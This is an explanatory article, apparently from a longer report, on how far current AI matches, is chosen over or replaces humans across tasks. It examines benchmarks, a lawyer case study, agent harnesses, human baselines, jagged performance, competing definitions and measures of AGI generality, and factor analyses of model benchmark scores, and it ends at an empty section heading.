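# Whether current AI competes with humans across general tasks, and what the evidence means for catastrophic-risk assessment

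## What it means for AI to compete with people across tasks

Whether current artificial intelligence (AI) competes with humans across general tasks is a question about the breadth of its abilities. Computer programs have beaten people at single activities, such as chess, for decades. Newer systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and respond to text with text, and the same model can draft a lease and debug software. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) identifies the change as the wide range of settings in which a single system now performs plausibly. Plausible performance is a much weaker standard than performing as well as a person. Researchers call the range of tasks a system can do at a stated level of performance its generality, and they disagree about how general current systems are.

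*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, covers tests of AI on paid digital work. As of February 2026, the top score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks from 44 occupations, was 74%. Human judges rated the work of the model GPT-5.2 Pro, which had web search and a tool for running code, as good as or better than a professional's on that share of tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, where judges also compared AI's work with a professional's, but on real freelance projects, the top score at the time was 4%, from the model Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who saw only one of these scores could conclude either that AI had caught up with professionals or that it had barely started, depending on which score it was.

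The question also comes up in arguments about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. Some people discount that risk because they regard AI as narrow, and others take its growing breadth as a warning. Both positions depend on how broad AI is, but there is no agreed way to measure that. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, says this lack of clarity leaves the risks of future systems poorly understood and makes effective policy harder to write. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons with people carry particular weight here because policymakers and the public already have some intuition about what humans can do.

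### Matching, being chosen, replacing

"Compete" has at least three senses. An AI system may match a person by doing a given task equally well. A customer or employer may choose it over the person after considering cost and reliability, or it may replace people in their jobs. People arguing about AI often shift from one sense to another, usually going straight from matching to replacing.

A claim that AI matches people is only about the quality of the work, not its cost. The claim must specify the task and the group of people the AI is compared with.

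Cost comes in when somebody has to choose. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the economics, sets out the usual framework: for each task a firm compares the cost of using a worker with the cost of using a machine, and gives the task to the cheaper one. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds a charge for risk. In simplified notation, an AI agent takes a human worker's place in that model if and only if

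$$c_{AI} + \lambda R_{AI} < c_{human} + \lambda R_{human}$$

Here *c* combines a base cost with a part that grows with skill or capability, *R* is the risk that comes with each worker, and λ is the weight the organization puts on risk.

A client choosing between an AI system and a person has to weigh the price of the work plus the expected cost of errors. Suppose an AI system checks a contract for $5 and misses a dangerous clause in 2% of contracts, while a lawyer charges $400 and misses one in 1%. If a missed clause costs the client $50,000, the AI's expected cost is $5 plus $1,000, and the lawyer's is $400 plus $500. The lawyer is the better buy at eighty times the price, even though the AI does as well on most contracts. If a missed clause costs only $5,000, the totals are $105 and $450, and the client should pick the AI, although its work is still worse. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*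 (2026) reaches a related result for whole sequences of work, finding that the cheapest arrangement can give AI a step at which people keep the advantage.

Whether AI replaces workers depends on the difference between a task and a job. A task is one bounded piece of work, while a job is a changing bundle of tasks with responsibility for the result. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, argues that labor markets price jobs rather than tasks, so AI's effect on an occupation depends on how much it costs to separate one task from the others. If separation costs little, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over part of the work while the human role narrows; if it costs a lot, the bundle is strong. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* explains these terms for a general audience. A summary of a talk on this work from the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance lists some reasons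 tasks are hard to separate: people need to synchronize their actions, knowledge from one task helps with another, and sometimes an employer can only measure the combined outcome. Its example is radiology. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that machines would displace radiologists, but they are now among the best-paid specialists and are being hired in record numbers. Besides reading scans, they talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide the hard cases.

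The mix of tasks in a job can change, which makes the effects of AI harder to forecast. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* notes that when AI takes over some tasks, the remaining ones may expand and new ones may appear, so simply subtracting the exposed tasks may overstate how much a job shrinks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that direct evidence of how AI changes the mix of tasks within real projects remains limited. Replacement can also be partial. If a firm needs seven lawyers where it once needed ten, it has replaced three people, but the job of lawyer still exists.

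### The case of a lawyer

O*NET is the standard database of occupations and the tasks they involve. The U.S. Department of Labor updates it through continuing surveys of workers, and occupation experts fill some gaps. For lawyers, O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* returns nine tasks. Several produce documents, such as preparing briefs, drafting and reviewing wills, leases and contracts, and searching public records to write an opinion. An AI system could match a competent lawyer on many of these, and perhaps on analyzing the likely outcome of a case. Other tasks require dealing with people, such as interviewing witnesses and supervising assistants. A state career site's page, *Lawyers*, adds representing clients in court and presenting cases to judges and juries.

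Even if the AI matched a good lawyer on every written task in that list, clients might still be unable to choose it. Lawyers typically need a state license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the American laws that forbid anyone without one to apply legal knowledge to a client's particular circumstances. It is unclear how these laws apply to AI, but they have restricted much simpler kinds of help. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people in New York with a check-box form for answering debt-collection lawsuits. It won a court order protecting it from the state's rules, but an appeals court later threw the order out.

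Even where AI may do the drafting, cheaper documents won't necessarily mean fewer lawyers. Curl and colleagues distinguish outputs, such as motions and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute. The outcome of a lawsuit depends on doing better than the other side, so if both sides can draft at almost no cost, both may simply file more. Judges would still need time to decide cases, and companies would still need time to understand contracts before signing them. Lawyers would draft less and spend more time advising clients and answering for that advice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that lawyers' employment will grow 4% from 2024 to 2034, and its newer projection is that legal occupations as a group will grow about as fast as the average through 2035. These forecasts could miss a sudden change.

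The protection is uneven. Estate planning has no opposing side to outdo, and one bar association that Curl and colleagues cite worries that AI will displace younger attorneys in particular. Some of the barriers are matters of policy. Arizona dropped its restrictions on who may own a law firm, and the number of businesses authorized under the new rules grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Because a state can open the market without any change in what AI can do, the survival of a job is weak evidence that AI cannot do its tasks.

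### From language model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a case file. To carry out a piece of work from start to finish, it needs other software, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. The model and harness together form an agent, which *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) writes as agent = model + harness.

The core of an agent harness is a loop, which *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes as invoking the model, executing an action, observing the result and repeating. For example, if a user asks for every lease in a folder that lacks a termination clause, the harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns a command to list the folder's contents. The harness runs the command and feeds the result back as new text. The model then returns a command to open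 the first lease, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) counts everything around this loop as part of the harness, including memory, permissions and rules for handling failed steps.

A score therefore measures a model and its harness together. Burnell and colleagues admit that this is a little odd, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose a system's inner workings and testing the model alone would not show how the system performs in use.

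A poor setup can also hide ability. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a system's best performance, through tools, time, budget and instructions. The Remote Labor Index shows how hard this is. Its projects call for work such as 3D models and product animations, but one of its harnesses ran on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop doesn't work, so the models had to use weaker programs. Early runs also had a one-hour limit, for projects that took freelancers 29 hours on average by their own account. The testers later lengthened the limit and installed more software, and the 4% score came after those changes. That makes it harder to blame the score on the setup alone, though Brand and Burnham still thought none of the harnesses was a particularly good fit. It is safest to treat a low score as a minimum estimate of what the system can do.

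### Benchmarks and human baselines

Most of the evidence about what AI can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. Fixed tasks leave out parts of real work. The tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed give the system one written request and grade the response, while an office worker would ask questions, get feedback and know something about the company's policies. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such tests to mean that people delegate more tasks to AI, but would not read them as the automation of whole professions. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) makes a similar criticism from organization theory, arguing that benchmarks grade technical difficulty and only patchily cover the coordination and governance that surround real work.

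Records of what people use AI for don't reliably show which tasks it can do as well as people. They can overstate its abilities, because a task may appear in them when someone was only experimenting or was supervising every step, as *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) warns. They can also leave out tasks that AI could help with. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compared estimates of where AI could save time with actual use of Anthropic's Claude, and the estimates were higher in every major group of occupations.

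To say anything about people, a benchmark also needs a human baseline: the performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group can reverse the verdict. Imagine a test with 100 faulty contract clauses, on which an AI system finds 70. Ordinary adults find 30, practicing contract lawyers 65, the best specialist 85, and a team of specialists who check one another's work 95. The system is then well above the average person and slightly above the typical professional, yet clearly below the best expert and further below the team. Any of the four could support a headline about "human-level" AI or the lack of it. (The numbers are made up, but the problem isn't.)

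Researchers have chosen quite different groups. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI, and they would report the percentage of that sample the system outperforms. Romero and colleagues want the whole world population. In their scheme the difficulty of a question is

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

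where *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and *B* sets the size of a step. With *B* = 10, a question that one person in ten gets right sits at level 1, and one that a single person in a thousand gets right sits at level 3. A routine point of contract law could score as very hard on this scale and still be easy for every contract lawyer. Nobody has tested the world's population, of course. Romero and colleagues have a language model extrapolate from groups such as schoolchildren in international tests, and although they report low errors for their best method where they could check it, the levels remain estimates.

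Breadth further complicates the choice of comparison. No single person is an expert in law, medicine and structural engineering, so a system that reached expert level in all three would exceed any individual without beating the experts in any field. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks as arguably a form of superintelligence. A large organization may be a fairer comparison for such a system than an individual.

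Whichever group of people researchers compare AI with, readers need to know who was in it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had. Without those details, a claim that a model is "better than humans" could rest on a comparison with a few graduate students who had too little time.

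### Jaggedness

A single score also averages over tasks, and AI's performance varies across them in ways that surprise people. AI can do well on some tasks and fail on others that people find no harder, a pattern usually called jaggedness. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes pockets of high competence and holes of high error, and notes that a small change in wording or formatting can move a system from one to the other. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked very similar.

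People's abilities are uneven too, but in ways that other people have learned to predict. An employer who sees a lawyer negotiate a difficult merger can safely assume that she can also number paragraphs. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such intuitions fail badly for AI, partly because current systems are poor at monitoring and correcting their own work, which is how competent adults compensate for their weaknesses.

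This unpredictability affects whether anyone would choose the AI. A lawyer who can't tell which of forty clauses a system got wrong has to read all forty, and the cost of using the AI includes her time. If she knew that the system always mishandled indemnity clauses, she could check those and trust the rest.

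## How generality is defined and measured

When abilities are this uneven, anyone who wants a single score for generality has to decide how much a weakness should count against a strength. For example, researchers might test two hypothetical systems in ten domains, such as mathematics and memory, and score each domain from 0 to 100. System A scores 50 in every domain, while System B scores 100 in five and 0 in the other five.

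| Rule for combining the scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 0 |
| Share of domains above a human level of 90 | 0% | 50% |

The arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, gives a tie. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero drags the result to zero and A comes out ahead. If the researchers instead count the domains in which a system beats a human level of 90, B wins, because A never gets there. (Set the human level at 40 and A wins again, by 100% to 50%.)

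Each rule suits some purpose. A firm that can send every task to whichever worker does it best would probably choose B, because half-competent work may be worth nothing to it. Someone who has to rely on one assistant for everything might prefer A. "More general" therefore has no definite meaning until someone picks a rule. The main proposals use different rules and score different things.

### Levels and grades

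*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses something close to the counting rule. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system with abilities as broad as a person's. The paper classifies a system as either narrow or general, and separately assigns it a level based on how many people it outperforms, so a chess program can reach the top level and still be narrow. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, a general system is "competent" when it beats the 50th percentile of skilled people, "expert" when it beats the 90th, and superintelligent when it beats everyone. The comparison covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, as in planning or self-evaluation.

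Skilled people are a tougher comparison than the broad sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues want. Todd points out that employers hire specialists for most jobs, so an AI would have to compete with skilled people. By his account, even the 2025 update of the paper rated current systems as "emerging" AGI, short of "competent". The levels are vague about what counts as "a wide range" of tasks. Two careful readers could apply them to System B, which is at expert level in half of its domains, and disagree about whether half is wide enough.

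Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality in five steps, from an agent that does a single task to one with the breadth of a human. They score it separately from autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of an agent's goals, so a system can be very general and still need constant supervision. In its 2025 AI Capability Indicators, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rates AI on five-level scales in nine areas, including language, social interaction, vision and robotics. Level five means matching human ability in that area. The OECD doesn't combine the nine ratings into a total, so the natural reading of "fully general" is level five in all of them. Some of the areas are physical, so a language model without a body could not qualify.

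### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's, and writes out the tasks involved. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

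The AI version has ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, each divided into narrower skills worth a few points apiece. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100%, which counts as AGI. The paper profiles two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, with GPT-5 run in its "Auto" mode.

| Ability (10 points each) | What the tasks involve | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
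| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was learned yesterday or last week | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
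| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reading, reacting, comparing | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points, at least 12 of which came from images and sound. Visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero, added 10 points, and the non-text parts of working memory added 2. Mathematics and reasoning together added 13. Both models scored zero on storage because neither could, for example, recall an address that a user had mentioned earlier in the day. On retrieval, both earned 4 of 6 points for listing ideas quickly but none of the 4 points for accuracy, because they invented facts too often.

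In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed profiles for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is a poor guide to newer models.

The total score is also easy to misread. People grade the definition's list of tasks by hand, using the best tests they can find, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals. A score of 100% describes someone highly proficient in everything on the list, including calculus and keeping a beat, and many well-educated adults would fall short of it. The researchers also warn that a system with 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, though their abstract gives the 57% total.

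### Making the gaps count

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns the amnesia problem into a formula. The arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for any weakness, and he thinks a general system should be at least adequate everywhere. He uses the family of generalized means,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the *s* are the domain scores, *n* is their number, and *p* sets how far strengths can compensate. At *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as *p* heads toward minus infinity only the worst domain matters. Instead of choosing one value, Fourati averages the result over all *p* from −1 to 1.

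GPT-5's score falls under this treatment from 58% (Fourati's total, rather than 57%) to a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of about 0%. Its average over the whole range is 24%, against 7% for GPT-4. Fourati finds it encouraging that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on some difficult reasoning tests, but this is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common unit.

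The 16% figure mostly reflects the value Fourati substitutes for zeros. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks. Using 1% instead gives about 39%, though nobody can measure the difference between a storage score of one millionth and one of one hundredth. The formula does show where an improvement would matter most. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 30% and nothing else changed, the arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points and the geometric mean would rise from 16% to roughly 55%.

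A deeper problem with harsh averaging is that the result depends on how finely the domains are divided. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but only 19% when Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean to the skills inside that domain. The drop occurs because GPT-5 scores zero for adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback), a skill worth one point out of 100. A deaf lawyer could likewise score zero for auditory processing, which would bring her geometric mean to about zero, although nobody would doubt that her intelligence is general. Harsh averaging therefore needs a separate argument that each domain is essential, which looks hard to make for hearing or musical judgment.

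### Success plotted against difficulty

Generality can be defined without a list of domains. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, define it as comprehensive performance up to a level of difficulty, because every agent has limited resources and can't be expected to succeed at everything. They measure generality separately from capability, which is how much difficulty the agent can handle.

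Suppose a steady agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, while an erratic agent solves half of the tasks at every level up to 10 and none beyond. If we plot success against difficulty, the area under the curve is 5 for both, so on that measure they are equally capable. But the steady agent's curve falls all at once, whereas the erratic agent has already lost half of its successes on the easiest tasks. One way to put a number on this is the spread of the difficulties at which success falls away:

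$$s = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \left(\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh\right)^2}$$

Here ψ(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*. The steady agent has a spread of √(25 − 25) = 0 and the erratic one √(50 − 25) = 5. An agent with a smaller spread is more general and its curve falls more steeply, and a fully general agent's curve drops straight down.

A weak system can therefore be fully general. A program that solved every trivial task and nothing else would have a perfect curve. The measures separate breadth from strength, which the average combines. Unlike a percentile, an agent's score on these measures also doesn't depend on which other agents it is compared with.

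The method needs a scale of difficulty, and the choice of scale can decide the result. If difficulty means how hard people find a task, jagged AI resembles the erratic agent, because it fails at things any adult can do. If difficulty means how much computation a task takes, people look erratic. They can instantly recognize a friend's face, which takes a lot of computation, but most can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, which takes very little.

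### Learning new skills

A system can do well on all of these measures because it learns quickly or because its developers trained it on nearly everything beforehand. Chollet (2019), an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that only the quick learning deserves to be called intelligence. Builders can buy skill at a task by putting in knowledge or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out the weights in his formal version, the idea is

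$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it gets while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has already encountered. If two programs learn to play a new board game equally well, one after 20 practice games and the other after 2 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent, provided it didn't start out knowing more about such games.

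On this view, nobody can say whether System A or System B is more intelligent without knowing how each got its scores. The measure also has no maximum, since a system could always learn faster or over a wider range of tasks. To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that assumes only knowledge close to what people are born with. The definition is hard to apply to language models beyond such puzzles, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data and so can't calculate the denominator of the fraction.

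Someone who only needs a lease drafted has no reason to care how the system learned to draft it. Learning matters more for whole jobs, because the tasks keep changing and earlier training may not cover the new ones. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence can be reduced to it.

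### The case for dropping intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that AI evaluations should measure generality instead of intelligence. They note that psychologists and neuroscientists have never agreed on what intelligence is. They also compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, the tests that grew out of Chollet's puzzles, with results on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. People did not reliably prefer the models that scored higher on ARC-AGI, and high scorers did not reliably do well on practical tasks such as answering questions or extracting information from text. This evidence is limited because people may prefer an answer for its tone, and a disagreement between two tests doesn't by itself show which one is worse.

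Their conceptual argument is stronger. They say tests for intelligence usually assume three things: that we want systems that do many things (generality), that some fixed set of tasks reveals ability (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains success (realism). They imagine three engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimizes for all three sports and gets a robot that adapts to each. The second settles on handball and badminton and gets a robot that fails at polo. The third assumes a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that no such quantity can satisfy the sports' conflicting demands.

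The story shows that someone can pursue breadth without believing in a common ability behind it. It doesn't show that no such ability exists, because Dhar and colleagues assume the conflict between the sports in their example. Whether AI test scores share an underlying factor is an empirical question.

Their replacement measure has trouble of its own. They first define a model's generality as its expected performance,

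$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right]$$

which is the average score of model *M* on tasks *t* drawn from a distribution *Q*. This is the arithmetic mean again, so if *Q* covers the ten domains evenly, A and B tie. If 80% of a firm's work falls in B's strong domains, B averages 80 and A still averages 50, so whoever chooses *Q* can choose the winner.

Dhar and colleagues later object to using averages. Two systems can have the same mean although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, and they don't think an evaluation should treat those systems as equivalent. This good objection also applies to their own first definition. Citing Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, they then use the curve of success against difficulty and define generality as 1 divided by a measure of the curve's spread.

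However, the formula uses the spread of the whole area under the curve, while the steepness of the fall depends only on the drop. For a system that solves everything up to difficulty *c* and nothing harder, the formula gives a spread of √(*c*³/12). When *c* = 3, the spread is 1.5 and the generality is 0.67. When *c* = 12, the spread is 12 and the generality is 0.08. Both systems have a perfectly sharp cutoff, yet the one that can solve problems four times as hard scores an eighth as high on generality. The formula ranks the steady agent above the erratic one because their capability is equal, but it can't fairly compare a weak system with a strong one, as anyone tracking AI progress would want to do.

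Despite these problems, evaluators should still pick a varied and representative sample of tasks at the time of testing and replace it as uses change. They don't need to wait for anyone to settle what intelligence is. Dhar and colleagues cite a result from learning theory that using *n* tasks instead of one shrinks the bound on the error in predicting performance on related tasks by a factor of about √*n*, so 25 tasks would make the bound about a fifth as wide. The result assumes that the new tasks come from the same environment as the old ones, which may not be true in a real job.

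### Whether human categories fit machines

Psychologists derived the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities from differences among people, and machines may not vary along the same lines. Researchers who accept the categories must still decide which ones to include. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten AI domains to a list of 16 broad human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. If the six were restored with equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on each, its total would fall from 57% to about 36%. Long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability in the same list, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise the total to about 61%.

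*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines several definitions of AGI, credits the psychometric approach with taking its structure from a theory that AI researchers can't revise to suit themselves. It also finds that researchers still choose how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and combine the scores.

A test can also measure something different when a machine takes it. Repeating a list of digits is hard for people because they have to hold the list in mind, whereas a language model still has the list in its input. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but this may show little more than that the text was still in their input.

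Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar problem, "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a missing ability. Users make up for a model's inability to store memories by pasting in everything relevant each time, and for its invented facts by attaching a search engine. They argue that these workarounds give a brittle illusion of generality and that very long inputs won't scale to work that needs weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues, who would test the whole system with its tools, would presumably be more willing to give credit for a workaround that works. This seems the better policy for judging whether AI competes with people, because a client doesn't care whether a system remembers her last letter or looks it up, so long as it gets the letter right. A test made up of long projects will show whether the workaround breaks down on them.

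Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, raise the more basic objection that people commit an "ascription fallacy" when they see a machine produce human-level results and conclude that it has the human ability behind them. Their main example is Centaur, a language model that its developers trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments and proposed as a step toward a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other models a description of one of the standard tasks but no special training, and in some comparisons these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. They conclude that predicting human behavior is poor evidence of thinking in a human way.

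This is a serious problem for anyone using AI to explain the mind. It matters less when judging whether AI can do a given task, since an unfamiliar process doesn't make the resulting contract any worse. But it limits what a test can show about work outside the test, so an employer should test an AI system on each skill the work needs.

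## Whether one general ability explains AI test scores

If AI models that did well at one skill also tended to do well at others, a model's score in law would help predict its score in programming, and testing every skill separately would be less necessary. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They describe this pattern using a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

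### Finding a common factor

The researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, which shows whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the other. Then they look for a weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. In principal component analysis, a common method, this sum is the first component, and the next component captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. Factor analysis, a related method, tries to separate the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one.

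How much the first component explains depends mostly on the correlations. If *k* benchmarks, rescaled to vary by the same amount, all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With ten unrelated benchmarks, the first component explains 10% of the variance in scores, which is one benchmark's worth. If every pair correlates at 0.6, it explains 64%. Chance makes the first component of a real table somewhat larger than the formula gives, so researchers often generate random tables of the same size and trust only components larger than those in the random tables.

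A general factor is different from generality, the range of tasks a model can do. The factor depends on the correlations between benchmark scores, not on their averages. If every model lost 20 points on every benchmark, the correlations would stay the same, so a group of models that did badly on everything could still have a strong general factor. Krakauer (2026) similarly notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities and not simply the number of abilities.

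### The early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad public benchmark. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. If every pair had correlated at exactly that level, one component would have explained about 58% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues found that three factors, which they labeled comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting how a text continues), described the data better. Together they explained 82% of the variance.

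The best evidence against a single general ability was that some models were good at one thing and poor at another. GPT-NeoX scored highest on language modeling but below average on comprehension and reasoning. Instruction tuning, extra training in following instructions, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modeling (−0.50).

Twenty-nine models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and the three factors fit the data poorly by the usual statistical standards. However, a method better suited to small samples found nearly the same three factors. The factors correlated with one another, and the correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51. A general ability could therefore underlie the three, as in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

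In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac reported a strong general factor across 12 tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and every test had a loading of at least 0.64 on it, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. But one factor didn't fit the data well, so they added a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing.

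To predict how models' performance would change as they grew, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that a small number of capability measures, extracted from standard benchmarks, link the computing power used in training to performance on complex tasks. Model families, such as the three sizes of Llama-2, would differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability. If so, a model's position on the general factor partly reflects how much computing power its developer used to train it.

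### Why scores move together

Later studies included many more models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on 10 benchmarks and finds that a single factor explains 75% of the variance. The paper calls this strong evidence of a general capability, but also a limitation of current testing, because many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. Burnell and colleagues had suspected that HELM's tests overlap in this way too, although its designers meant it to test a wide variety of abilities. Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that none of the tests requires.

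Epoch AI found that benchmarks from different categories rank models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.68, only a little below the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, which, Epoch AI warns, differ on almost any task. Similarly, among children between 5 and 15, those with bigger feet know more words because they are older, so the correlation is not evidence of a general ability behind both.

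Model size has a similar effect. All three of Burnell and colleagues' factors rose with it. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), size explained only 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. That leaves most of the variance to other causes, including the quality of the training data and the effort developers put into further training after the initial run.

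Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, examines the variation in scores that a general dimension does not explain. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch estimated missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. The first component captured about half the variance, and the weights on its main benchmarks were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for difficult science questions to 0.19 for the hardest mathematics. Most of the other components were no larger than those in random data.

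The second component was borderline. It gave positive weight to office work and computer use, and negative weight to understanding video and very hard mathematics. This combination puzzled the analyst, but a colleague said it described Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look about the same either way, but only in the deep world would high scores be a good reason to expect success on untested tasks.

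The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models didn't turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, though that training could still improve performance on other tasks. A better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that wasn't in any model's training data. But outsiders don't know what the training data contains, and the benchmarks that attract attention tend to be those on which the best models do badly. Some mixture of the two worlds seems likely on present evidence, but we can't work out the proportions from the size of the first component.

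### The Epoch Capabilities Index

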